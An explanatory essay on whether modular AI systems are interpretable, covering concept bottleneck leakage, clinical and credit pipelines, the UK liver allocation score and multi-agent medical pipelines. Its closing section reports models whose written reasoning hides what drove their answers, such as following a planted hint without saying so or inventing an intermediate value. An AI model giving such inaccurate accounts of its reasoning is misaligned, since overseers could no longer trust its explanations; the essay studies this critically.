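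Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights that each model's predictor used for a species. The strict model and the hybrid trained with the extra penalty shared an average of 4.31 of the five. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the penalty shared 2.01 with the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the well-trained hybrid should not count as interpretable if the strict model does.

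One answer is that the five largest weights can't show what hundreds of smaller ones add up to. The hybrid was 26 points more accurate than the strict model, and most of that advantage presumably came from units that nobody can name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user can't fully reconstruct the hybrid's reasoning, but says the same of any model with an incomplete list of attributes. That seems to confuse explaining why a bird is a crow, which takes more than 22 attributes, with explaining why the predictor answered "crow". If the predictor receives only those attributes, they can fully explain its answer. The strict model's list would therefore be a complete explanation, although its answers are less accurate.

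Whether a more accurate model is preferable to a more fully explained one depends on the use. A doctor who can examine the patient may reasonably want the more accurate model and accept a partial explanation. An American lender has to give a refused applicant the principal reasons it actually used, and the applicant cannot check or contest a reason like "unlabelled unit 317".

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the unlabelled part retains the information about the answer that the concept list lacks. The second, localisation, is that whatever a concept contributes to the answer sits in the part that an override changes. The paper concedes that some leaky models barely respond to overrides when the list is incomplete. It also accepts that models may learn spurious shortcuts, but treats this as a general problem of neural networks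 and doesn't try to address it.

The two camps disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues agree that a strict bottleneck must lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. For future work, they propose an extra, openly unlabelled variable to hold the missing information, which is close to the hybrid design. Steerling-8B, the language model with named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder, follows the same plan on a larger scale. The two camps differ more in their measurements than in their designs. Almudévar and colleagues measure what someone could recover from the concept values, while Espinosa Zarlenga measures accuracy, concept detection and the response to overrides.

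### When a correct correction makes the answer worse

Suppose a different predictor calculates 40 × lesion − 30 × old scar and diagnoses disease when the result is above 20. A healthy patient has a lesion and an old scar, but the encoder misses both.

| Doctor's corrections | Lesion | Old scar | Score | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | No disease (right) |
| Lesion only | 1 | 0 | 40 | Disease (wrong) |
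| Lesion and scar | 1 | 1 | 10 | No disease (right) |

The doctor's first correction is accurate, but it turns a right answer into a wrong one. A test that corrected every concept at once would not detect this problem, but a busy doctor may well stop after one correction.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that this kind of harm can occur even when leakage satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as anyone likes. Correcting a concept can still increase the average error by an arbitrarily large amount, because the predictor has learned to combine the unlabelled information with the encoder's usual mistakes, and a correction changes only the concept. The position paper had already said that the two conditions alone couldn't guarantee useful overrides, and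 the proof shows how serious that gap can be. The proof uses a constructed case, so it doesn't show how often real models have the problem.

Verghese and colleagues made 80 lists of 50 bird concepts and trained hybrid models on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders, and called an order harmful if the model's average loss at any intermediate step was higher than with no corrections. For models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra penalty, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the loss, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful.

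Adding a further penalty for any single correction that increases the loss brought this down to 51.4%. It also cut the average worst increase during a sequence of corrections from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 78.1%. The 51.4% counts even tiny increases. But the loss is an average over many images, so an order that counts as safe could still make the answer worse for particular birds. The orders were also random, whereas a radiologist would probably start with the finding that looked most suspicious. Harm was greater when the concept list left out more of what determined the answer.

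Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to keep the unlabelled part consistent with the correction. Their model learns how the named and unnamed values vary together. With one of each, an override moves the unnamed value by

(covariance ÷ variance of the named value) × size of the correction

If the covariance is 0.5 and the variance is 1, raising the lesion value by 2 raises the unnamed value by 1. Marcou and colleagues report that their model predicts better than competing models on incomplete lists and that overrides still work. But a doctor who changes one visible finding also changes other values that she can't see or name.

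In all these simulations, the corrections came from the dataset's own labels, so the results show what a perfectly informed user could achieve, but real doctors may correct the wrong things.

### Right answers from modules that don't do their jobs

A concept bottleneck has only one intermediate stage. Neural module networks have several, each named for its task. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", one module should find the dogs in a picture, another keep only the black ones, and others count both groups and compare the totals.

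Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked whether a network's modules did what their names described. Given a picture of two dogs, only one of them black, the network correctly judged a sentence about the picture to be false. But its "find" module had missed one dog because it was also filtering by colour. Someone who saw only the answer and the names of the steps would have had no reason to suspect a mistake.

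To test this systematically, the researchers had people mark the correct output of every module for 536 examples with pictures and 215 with text, then compared these with the modules' actual outputs. For pictures, a module counted as passing on an object if it assigned a high probability to a region that overlapped enough with the one a person had drawn. Networks trained only on final answers did not learn to perform their named steps, even when the researchers supplied the correct sequence of modules.

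This failure differs from leakage. The output of "find dogs" was wrong, whereas the hospital's "lesion present" may be true of both patients and still omit what separated them. Comparing outputs with human labels can catch a wrong output but may miss leakage. What Subramanian and colleagues call faithfulness has the same limit, because they judge whether each module's output is correct, and a correct output could still carry extra information to the next module.

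The proposed remedies limit what each module can do. If the counting module has access to the image, it can learn to find and filter the dogs itself, so the earlier modules get little useful feedback. A counter that only adds up probabilities can't do this, but it makes crude mistakes, such as counting one dog when twenty regions each have a 5% chance of containing one. The researchers also tried a compromise, a counter with fewer than 300 adjustable numbers that accounts for overlapping regions without seeing the image.

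Leaving out a necessary module can also make another module's label misleading. Without a module to pick the largest number, a "find touchdowns" module in a question about American football has to find the longest touchdown instead. Subramanian and colleagues also trained some modules directly on labelled examples of their own tasks, and gave modules word representations that didn't include information from the rest of the sentence. Changes like these made the modules much better at their named jobs, with little loss of accuracy.

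### When can a label be trusted?

The first step is to compare the module's output with independent labels for individual cases. The labels in the standard bird benchmark don't allow this, because Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy originals by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings". A network could therefore reach the reported concept accuracy of about 97% by identifying the species and outputting its usual attributes, even for photographs where the wings are hidden. Similarly, a medical system could identify a patient's disease and then list the textbook findings.

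The next module should also receive only what the screen shows. If the screen shows "lesion present" for both patients, the predictor should get the same value for both. If this lowers accuracy too much, the hospital can add an unlabelled channel, but it should then show how much of each score came from that channel and test whether the answer changes without it. If the channel supplied half of a score, for example, the doctor would know that the listed findings explain only the other half.

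Overrides need testing one at a time, in realistic combinations, and all together. One easy test is to enter the value the screen already displays. The diagnosis should stay the same, but it changed in the example of the two patients.

These results do not automatically carry over to new conditions. An encoder that learned to recognise scans from a specialist clinic may pass every test at the hospital that trained it and fail at another, so the second hospital has to repeat the checks on its own scans. The first hospital also has to repeat them after any retraining, because retraining can change what a unit encodes without changing its label.

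## What does joining modules reveal, and what does it hide?

A modular design can make a failure easier to find and fix. The clearest evidence comes from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that reads three-dimensional retinal scans and recommends how urgently each patient should see a specialist.

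### A new scanner at the eye hospital

A segmentation neural network turns the scan into a tissue map by labelling every point with one of 15 classes, which cover healthy tissue, signs of disease and flaws in the image. A classification network then uses the map to recommend one of four referrals, from "urgent" to "observation only".

The researchers trained the segmentation network on 877 scans partly labelled by hand, and the classification network on 14,884 scans with known correct referrals. On 997 new patients, the system recommended the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. The best two of eight human experts got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong when they used the scans alone. The system never recommended observation alone for a patient who needed urgent referral.

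De Fauw and colleagues then gave the system scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's machine, and the error rate rose to 46.6%. The tissue maps showed that this happened because the segmentation network had treated the unfamiliar appearance of the scans as extra layers of retina. The system runs five copies of this network, and their maps now disagreed strongly. Staff could see this warning without knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

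To fix this, people labelled parts of 152 scans from the new machine, and the researchers retrained the segmentation network on old and new scans together but left the classification network unchanged. The system then got 4 of the 116 referrals wrong, or 3.4%. That is too few cases to tell whether it works better on the new machine than on the old one, but its accuracy clearly recovered. The retraining required no new scans with confirmed referral decisions, which researchers can establish only by following up patients' records. On 61 scans from a third make of scanner, retraining on six labelled examples reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

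The repair is also evidence against leakage in the tissue maps. The classification network worked just as well with the retrained network's maps, so it probably relied mostly on the tissue itself. This evidence is weaker because the two segmentation networks shared so much training data.

On the original scanner, the two-part system was no more accurate than a single network that went straight from scan to referral. Both had an error rate of 5.5%. That comparison doesn't show how many new scans the single network would have needed to adapt to another machine. *iERM*, a later two-stage system that grades a scar-like membrane on the retina, outperformed a single network, including on two external datasets.

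De Fauw and colleagues acknowledge that a map with one label per point may leave out information that other diagnoses need. They suggest adding channels for continuous features such as inflammation. Those channels would need the same checks for leakage as the values in a concept bottleneck model.

### Three good modules in a row

Suppose a pipeline has three modules that are each right in 95% of cases. If their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the pipeline is right in

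0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857

or 85.7% of cases. A maker could truthfully advertise three modules with 95% accuracy and still sell a pipeline that gets one case in seven wrong.

Depending on how much the three modules' errors overlap, the pipeline is right between 85% of the time, if they never fail on the same case, and 95% of the time, if they all fail on the same cases. A bigger worry is that engineers may have measured each module's 95% on clean inputs, since an accuracy figure holds only for inputs like those in the test. At Moorfields, the classification network didn't change when the new scanner arrived, but bad tissue maps made nearly half of its recommendations wrong.

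A later module may catch an earlier module's mistake, so assuming that any error spoils the result can be too pessimistic. *From engineering principles to healthcare practice* (Domingues, 2026) describes a clinical system that checks the output of learned models against written medical rules. The system's rate of contraindicated recommendations was 6% with the rules and 18% without them. Domingues calls this a 78% reduction in guideline violations, although a fall from 18% to 6% is a 67% reduction.

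### A repair that makes the answer wrong

Modules can also hide each other's errors. In a hypothetical clinic, a reading module extracts a patient's blood pressure from a monitor, and a treatment module recommends medication at 140 or above. The reading module has always reported values 10 points too high, and the treatment module, which was trained on those values, learned to subtract 10 before applying the threshold. If a patient's true pressure is 145, the reading module reports 155, the treatment module subtracts 10, and the pipeline correctly recommends medication, so the recommendation doesn't reveal the reading module's error.

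| State of the pipeline | Reading on the screen | Value after the treatment module's adjustment | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 155 | 145 | Medication (right) |
| Reading module repaired | 145 | 135 | No medication (wrong) |
| Both modules repaired | 145 | 145 | Medication (right) |

The original pipeline gives the right answer even though each module would fail if tested alone. If an engineer repairs only the reading module, its output becomes accurate but the recommendation becomes wrong. A doctor who correctly overrode the reading would cause the same error, as can happen in a concept bottleneck model.

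De Fauw and colleagues could replace their segmentation network safely because the new one produced the same kind of map. Engineers who want to swap modules this way need to define what an intermediate output means and rerun the whole pipeline after every replacement.

### Which module caused the bad caption?

This kind of interaction also occurs in real systems, such as the photo-captioning pipeline that Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*. A detector lists words for what is in the picture and scores each one. A language model, which has no access to the picture, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then picks the caption that best fits the picture.

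One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the picture. The detector had listed "blender" with a score of 0.57, the language model had built an unlikely sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low detector score. A better output from any of the three might have prevented the mistake, so it makes little sense to blame one module. In another case, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and mentioned a person instead.

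Nushi and colleagues therefore looked for the repair that would help most. For 1,000 images, they paid online workers to correct one module's output, ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrected version, and asked workers to rate the final captions.

| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
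| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers wrongly expected improvements to the detector to help more than improvements to the reranker. But even perfect reranking can't help when every available caption is bad, and for 19.2% of the images, most workers said that was the case.

Correcting only the objects in the detector's list raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, slightly more than correcting objects and activities together. Correcting only the activities lowered it to 57.1%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but Nushi and colleagues also found captions that got worse because the language model couldn't make a sensible sentence from the corrected words, such as "A woman holding an office".

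The full set of repairs and ratings cost $1,850. The method is harder to apply to high-stakes pipelines because it requires people to recognise a module's correct output. An eye specialist can redraw a tissue map, at some expense. Nobody can correct the baker's 70% chance of repayment in the same way, because whether or not she repays, the outcome won't show what the percentage should have been. A bank can check such estimates only over many borrowers.

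### Fair modules, unfair pipeline

Fairness doesn't carry over reliably from the modules to the pipeline either. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, mainly use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a decision should have similar chances of a good result. For a yes-or-no decision,

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) and p(v) are the chances that two people, u and v, get a yes, and D(u, v) is how different u and v are for that purpose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

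One of their examples is a college that makes separate decisions about admission and financial aid. Suppose that two equally able students each have an 80% chance of admission and neither can attend without a grant. The aid office judges by financial need and gives the poorer student a 90% chance of a grant and the other student 40%. If the decisions are independent, the students' chances of attending are 72% and 32%. Each office has followed its own standard, but two equally able students have very different chances of going to college.

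Group averages can mislead in another way. Dwork and Ilvento compare two groups with the same average chance of a yes. In group A, half the people have a 100% chance and half have 50%. Everyone in group B has a 75% chance. The first two rows of the table follow their calculation, and the last row applies the same numbers to a pipeline in which an applicant must pass two independent checks.

| | Group A | Group B |
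|---|---|---|
| One decision | 75% | 75% |
| At least one yes from two lenders | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| A yes from both of two checks | 62.5% | 56.25% |

Group B does better when an applicant needs only one positive decision, and group A does better when an applicant needs both. Testing one decision alone would show no difference between the groups, and the result couldn't be used to predict which group the complete system would favour.

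Dwork and Ilvento warn that the group figures are themselves unreliable. When people apply to two lenders, the lower chance within group A rises from 50% to 75% while the higher stays at 100%, so individuals end up closer together even though the groups move apart. Requiring two checks instead lowers the 50% chance to 25%, which moves those individuals further apart.

They conclude that testing components alone can't show that a system is fair, or that it is unfair, since components that look unfair separately can combine into a fair whole. An auditor also has to decide which final outcome matters. For the florist, that might be any loan offer or only one large enough to buy the van.

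### Passing credit back along a chain

An American lender that refuses credit because of a low credit score must name the facts behind the score, and those facts may be inside another company's model. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) proposes DeepSHAP, a method for tracing the refusal back to those facts.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. To apply it to a model, an analyst compares the applicant with another customer, called the baseline. The analyst replaces the baseline's facts with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how much each replacement changes the prediction. A fact's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of replacement. These values always add up to the difference between the two predictions.

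Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment from an applicant's credit score and income. It gives the baseline customer an 80% chance of repaying and a carpenter a 60% chance. Replacing only the baseline customer's score with the carpenter's lowers the 80% to 66%, and replacing only the income lowers it to 76%.

| Order of changes | Effect of the score | Effect of income |
|---|---|---|
| Score, then income | −14 points | −6 points |
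| Income, then score | −16 points | −4 points |
| Average | −15 points | −5 points |

The credit agency now explains its own model. The carpenter's score is 100 points below the baseline's, with 60 of those points due to late payments and 40 to a short credit history. DeepSHAP divides the score's 15 percentage points in the same proportions:

late payments: −15 × 60/100 = −9

short credit history: −15 × 40/100 = −6

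These and the 5 points for income account for the whole 20-point difference. The bank can now tell the carpenter that late payments are his biggest problem, although its own model never received his payment record.

Neither company has to reveal its model. The bank tells the agency how much the credit score contributed to the bank's result, and the agency returns how much of that came from each underlying fact. But both companies must cooperate and use the same baselines, so both need data on the same comparison customers. If the agency refuses, the explanation can name the credit score but not the facts behind it.

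Chen, Lundberg and Lee studied a simulated chain built from real credit data, in which a fraud model and a credit model supplied scores to a bank's model. Explaining the bank's model alone showed mainly that the two scores were important. Tracing that importance back through the fraud and credit models revealed facts behind the scores, such as how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account and how recently they had missed payments.

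The researchers checked DeepSHAP's results by hiding the five facts with the most positive or negative credit and measuring how the prediction changed. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that require access to every model, and was several orders of magnitude faster. This is good evidence that it finds influential facts, but the experiment did not test whether applicants could use the explanations.

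The explanation changes with the baseline. In a model that predicts deaths within fifteen years, comparing a 74-year-old man with the general population made his age and sex look very important. Comparing him with other older men reduced the effect of age, removed the effect of sex and made his physical activity much more prominent. A bank could give the carpenter different main reasons depending on whether it compared him with all applicants or only with successful ones. Both explanations could be correct, so the bank should say which comparison it used.

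DeepSHAP is also an approximation when it passes credit through several models. Suppose another applicant's late payments lower his score by 50 points and his long credit history raises it by 50, so his score equals the baseline's. DeepSHAP then gives no credit to the score, and therefore none to the late payments or the long history. If a 10-point increase in the score raises the output of the bank's model by 1.5 percentage points, a Shapley calculation on the whole chain would give −7.5 percentage points to the late payments and +7.5 to the long history. Averaging over many baselines makes an exact tie like this less important.

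Chen, Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to have all the desirable properties of exact approaches. They think exact methods or interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, but say these are often infeasible when different companies own the models.

Even an exact attribution doesn't show which module is faulty. In the clinic example, it would correctly show that the blood pressure reading determined the recommendation, but not that the reading was 10 points too high or that the treatment module was correcting for it.

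### The liver score

Britain's system for allocating donated livers has very few modules, and people can read all of them. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page explains that since 2018 the scheme has matched livers to adults across the whole country. Its aims are to increase the years of life gained from transplants and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. For most patients, the ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score, which NHS Blood and Transplant defines as

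five-year survival after a transplant from this donor − five-year survival on the waiting list

Two statistical models supply these estimates. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the developers built both from national registry data and simulated the resulting allocations on separate patients. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the models are regressions that use 28 facts about the donor and the patient. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

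The five-year limit causes the problem. Narayanan and colleagues say that most groups of patients can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years if they receive a transplant. Younger patients are more likely than older ones to survive five years without a transplant. The other figures in this example are invented.

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive in the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.5 |
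| Years alive in the next five, without one | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **1.0** | **2.5** |
| Remaining years of life, with a transplant | 30 | 13 |
| Remaining years of life, without one | 6 | 2.5 |
| **Gain over a whole life** | **24** | **10.5** |

Every prediction in the table could be accurate, and the subtraction is correct. The older patient still ranks first, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. Someone who tested each model separately would find nothing wrong, because the problem is what the developers chose to subtract. They chose a five-year period because data for it were readily available.

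The limit also makes the model of survival with a transplant nearly irrelevant. If almost everyone has a predicted survival of about 4.5 years with a transplant, the ranking depends mainly on who would die soonest without one. Putting the sickest patients first is a defensible policy, but it differs from the scheme's stated aim of increasing the years of life gained. Narayanan and colleagues accept the finding of follow-up studies that the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced. They suspect this is because it assesses need better or shares livers nationally.

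### Young patients and the official reply

TechInformed cites BBC figures showing that younger people wait 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Narayanan and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in *The Lancet* that they say confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

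NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it was wrong to say that nobody under 40 could receive a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 had received livers by other routes. These figures, which Narayanan and colleagues added to their article, show that young patients can receive a liver through the score, but they don't refute the claim of bias. That would require comparing how many patients of each age were waiting, how ill they were and how long they waited.

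Publishing the method helped people find the problem. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that a five-year limit would underestimate the benefit to younger patients. Later, a 31-year-old patient discovered the effect of age by using an online calculator that a surgeon and his team had built. She had asked the health service for an explanation and been told repeatedly that she wouldn't understand. The patient group's warning had not changed the design, so in this case transparency exposed the fault without giving people the power to correct it.

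### A fault between two readable models

Another fault, harder to see, involved the scheme's separate regressions for patients with and without liver cancer, which were built from different data. Narayanan and colleagues report that changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, increased the predicted survival on the waiting list. The higher prediction lowered the patient's score, and patients with cancer rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years.

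Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argue in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that transparent algorithms let patients and clinicians understand the basis for decisions. The regressions in the UK scheme were already readable, but a cancer diagnosis determined which set applied, so a doctor could study the coefficients in each set and still miss the implausible jump between them. Finding the jump required running patients through the complete system.

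NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022. According to Narayanan and colleagues, the update corrected the bias against cancer patients but not the effect on younger patients.

A wider review followed. The British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute that March, and PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) again asked for more weight on years of life beyond the five-year limit. NHS Blood and Transplant's (2025) allocation policy, in effect from October, lists changes to the rules for splitting livers and to the number that can be accepted at once, but none to the score. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter on implausible output, would help lead its implementation. Manas did not say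 in the bulletin whether the five-year limit would change.

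## Do pipelines of language-model agents show how they decide?

The two regressions behind the liver score each pass on a number, but in a newer kind of pipeline the modules are language models that pass on text. Developers give each model written instructions to play a role, such as radiologist or reviewer, and call the result an agent. One agent might describe the case, several others comment on it, and a last one write the recommendation. Because anyone can read these messages afterwards, developers often present the transcript as an audit trail.

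Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, describe a pipeline of language-model agents for business and policy problems. They say it turns reasoning into "auditable artifacts", such as tables of scores and decision trees, so that users can inspect the steps instead of getting an opaque answer. They claim only to record the options considered and the model's ratings of them, not to explain what happens inside the model.

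### A table that anyone can check

Their main test uses a planning method developed by Frederic Vester. Agents playing the parts of stakeholders propose factors that matter to a problem. Another agent scores how strongly each factor influences every other, from 0 (no effect) to 3 (even small changes have large effects). Ordinary software then adds up the scores. A factor's active sum is its total influence on the others, and its passive sum is the total influence it receives. A factor is "active" if only its active sum is above average, "reactive" if only its passive sum is, "critical" if both are and "buffering" if neither is.

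This invented example has three factors:

| Influence of | on fuel price | on air freight | on emissions | Active sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | – | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Air freight | 0 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Emissions | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| **Passive sum** | 0 | 3 | 4 | |

Both kinds of sum average 2.33, so fuel price is active, air freight is critical and emissions are reactive. A user can check this by hand. But if the agent had scored the effect of fuel price on air freight as 1 instead of 2, both averages would be 2, fuel price would become buffering and air freight would become active. A planner looking for the best variable to act on would get different advice, and the table doesn't explain why the language model gave a score of 2.

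Pehlke and Jansen ran the pipeline 100 times on a real logistics problem, shipping clothes from Shanghai to the Nordic countries, and compared the results with a human study that used the same method. On average, a run found 55.5% of the human study's 26 factors. The pipeline gave matching factors the same role 57% of the time, so a typical run reproduced about three in ten of the human study's factors with the same role.

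Pehlke and Jansen attribute the modest agreement on roles to the method's sensitivity to small changes in the scores, and point out that human workshops would vary too. That is probably right, and it means that a user who reads the table from a single run can't tell whether the next run would produce the same recommendation.

They also had a language model grade each run out of 100. The runs averaged 93.0, and the human study scored 93. The grader was a version of GPT-5, the model that had produced the runs, so it may have favoured its own style. It also gave the runs an average of 11.2 points out of 14 for scenario design, although the pipeline leaves out the method's scenario steps, so it may have been rewarding text that sounded like scenario planning. None of these tests checked whether changing a score in the table would change the written recommendation.

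Similar claims appear in medicine. *A Multi-Agent Audit Framework for High-Stakes Reasoning* (Ye, Yu and Zhang, 2026) describes a pipeline of four agents that estimates the severity of depression from interview transcripts on a scale from 0 to 24. One agent extracts symptoms, a second looks up psychiatric criteria, a third works out a severity estimate and the fourth checks the reasoning. On 37 test interviews, the average error fell from 5.35 points with a single prompt to 5.02 with the pipeline, which is still about the width of a severity band. The paper reports an interpretability score of 91.3% for the pipeline, against 61.5% for the single prompt. That score measures whether the reasoning cites relevant evidence from the interview and the psychiatric references, so an agent could score well while basing its severity estimate on something else.

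### Ten ways for a panel of agents to fail

Many medical pipelines imitate a meeting of specialists. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built an audit for these pipelines, MedAgentAudit, which they describe in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*. They ran six published architectures on six sets of medical questions, three with text only and three with images, using four language models for each kind, for a total of 14,400 cases. In some architectures, "doctor" agents analyse the case, another agent combines their views, and the doctor agents review the summary until they agree. In another, the agents discuss the case and then vote.

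The researchers had a language model label the problems in 720 transcripts. Two clinical experts condensed the labels into ten types of failure, and an expert check of 360 more transcripts turned up no others. The language model Gemini-3-Flash then served as an automated auditor, looking for the ten failures at fixed points in every case without interfering in the discussion. Doctors checked 400 of its judgements, 20 flagged steps and 20 unflagged ones for each type of failure.

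| Failure | Share of cases | Flags that doctors rejected, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the facts or the image | 16.63% | 7 |
| Answers without using the required input, such as the image | 4.59% | 3 |
| Assigns the wrong specialists | 22.71% | 1 |
| Gives generic comments in a specialist role | 42.73% | 8 |
| Repeats initial views | 98.42% | 3 |
| Leaves a conflict unresolved in discussion | 9.33% | 6 |
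| Suppresses a correct minority view | 5.11% | 6 |
| Follows a role's authority instead of the evidence | 28.76% | 7 |
| Ignores contradictions behind an agreed answer | 5.48% | 3 |
| Contradicts itself between rounds | 18.53% | 4 |

Each percentage covers only the cases in which the auditor looked for that failure. The auditor checked 12,451 cases for misread facts. This excludes the easy questions that one architecture sends to a single agent, because they produce no discussion to audit.

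The figure for repeated views is less alarming than it looks, because a case counts if the auditor flagged repetition at any step, and repeating a view does no harm when the view is right, as it usually was on the easier questions. But the repetition does mean that an agent's agreement is rarely an independent second opinion. In MedAgentAudit, the radiologist, the surgeon and the chair of each panel were all the same language model with different instructions. Three doctors who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases if their errors are independent, but in only 80% if they always make the same mistakes.

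The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Across all the questions, the language models working alone were right 73.7% of the time, and the six architectures ranged from 70.2% to 74.3%. But the results varied by question set. Every architecture did better than Gemini-3-Flash alone on one set of difficult exam questions, while all of them did worse than GPT-5.2 alone on questions about research abstracts.

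An early error can also spread through the text. In one case, an agent chose the right answer about a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. Later agents relied on its description of a surgical scene, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer. In another case, three specialist agents picked the same option using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that combined their views described the conflict as a difference in terminology. A doctor who saw only the conclusion would have seen unanimous support in both cases.

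Correct minority views were suppressed in 5.11% of all audited cases, but this understates how often such views were suppressed when they existed, because the total includes cases in which no agent held one. The rate was 3.75% in first-round summaries and between 17% and 19% in the second and third rounds. Deference to authority also rose, from 35% of first-round summaries to 69% of third-round ones. Zhu, Gu and colleagues take this to mean that authority bias strengthens as the discussion goes on. They may be right, but several of the architectures hold another round only if the agents still disagree, so later rounds contain a higher share of difficult cases, which could explain part of the rise.

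The audit also shows that transcripts are useful, because nobody could have found the imaginary clamp without the agents' messages. But the auditor only read what the agents wrote. If the summary adopted the "radiologist" agent's opinion and the stated reason was that agent's role, the auditor could flag authority bias. To test whether the label affected the summary, someone would have to rerun the case with the same opinion coming from an agent labelled "surgeon".

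### What does a reported rate of 5% mean?

The doctors rejected 48 of the auditor's 200 flags and found failures in 6 of the 200 steps that it had passed. So 76% of flags were right, and 3% of unflagged steps contained a failure. Suppose the auditor flags 5% of steps for some failure. If those error rates hold, the true rate is

0.05 × 0.76 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0665

or about 6.7%. The false alarms and the misses partly cancel out, but the misses matter more because there are so many more unflagged steps.

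The same calculation lowers the auditor's reported sensitivity, the share of real failures it catches. Zhu, Gu and colleagues report 96.5%, but half of the steps in their validation sample were flagged ones. If the auditor flags only 5% of steps, it catches 380 of the 665 failures in every 10,000 steps, or 57%. A hospital that relied on it to find rare failures could miss about 43% of them.

Even these corrected figures are rough, because they pool ten types of failure. For suppressed minority views, the doctors rejected 6 of 20 flags and found no failures in 20 unflagged steps. Applying those results directly lowers the published rate from 5.11% to about 3.6%. But with only 20 unflagged steps checked, up to about 14% of all unflagged steps could still contain failures, which would put the true rate near 17%. The doctors also judged single steps, whereas the published rates count whole cases,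 and a case with many steps gives the auditor more chances to raise a false alarm.

The doctors often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.50 on whether minority views were suppressed and 0.41 on whether contradictions were ignored. Comparisons between models also call for caution, because the auditor, Gemini-3-Flash, was one of the models under audit. It found misread facts in 8% of its own image cases, compared with 15% for GPT-5.2 and 58% for the worst model. Gemini-3-Flash may be better at reading medical images, or it may overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

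### Why written reasoning can leave out the cause

Even an auditor that never made mistakes would have to rely on the agents' written reasoning. Language models often write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps become part of the input for the next words, so they can influence the answer. But the model can still use the whole case and everything it learned in training, whereas a strict concept bottleneck model bases its answer only on its list of concepts.

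*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for written reasoning to explain an answer faithfully. The steps must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on them and not on a hidden reason, the steps must mention every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The paper then collects experiments in which models failed to meet one or more of these conditions.

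In one experiment, researchers rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions too, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their written reasoning supported the chosen answer and never mentioned the pattern. In another experiment, researchers added a suggested answer to the question. Models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. An analysis of one model's internal computation on a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4" showed that the model had worked backwards from the 4 and made up an intermediate value to fit.

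Models can also correct mistakes without noting the correction in their written steps. A model might write that the long side of a triangle is 16, then use the correct value, 13, in the final sum. Following the written steps would give a different result, so they must leave out part of the calculation. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying digits, but its internal computation had combined a rough estimate with something like a memorised table.

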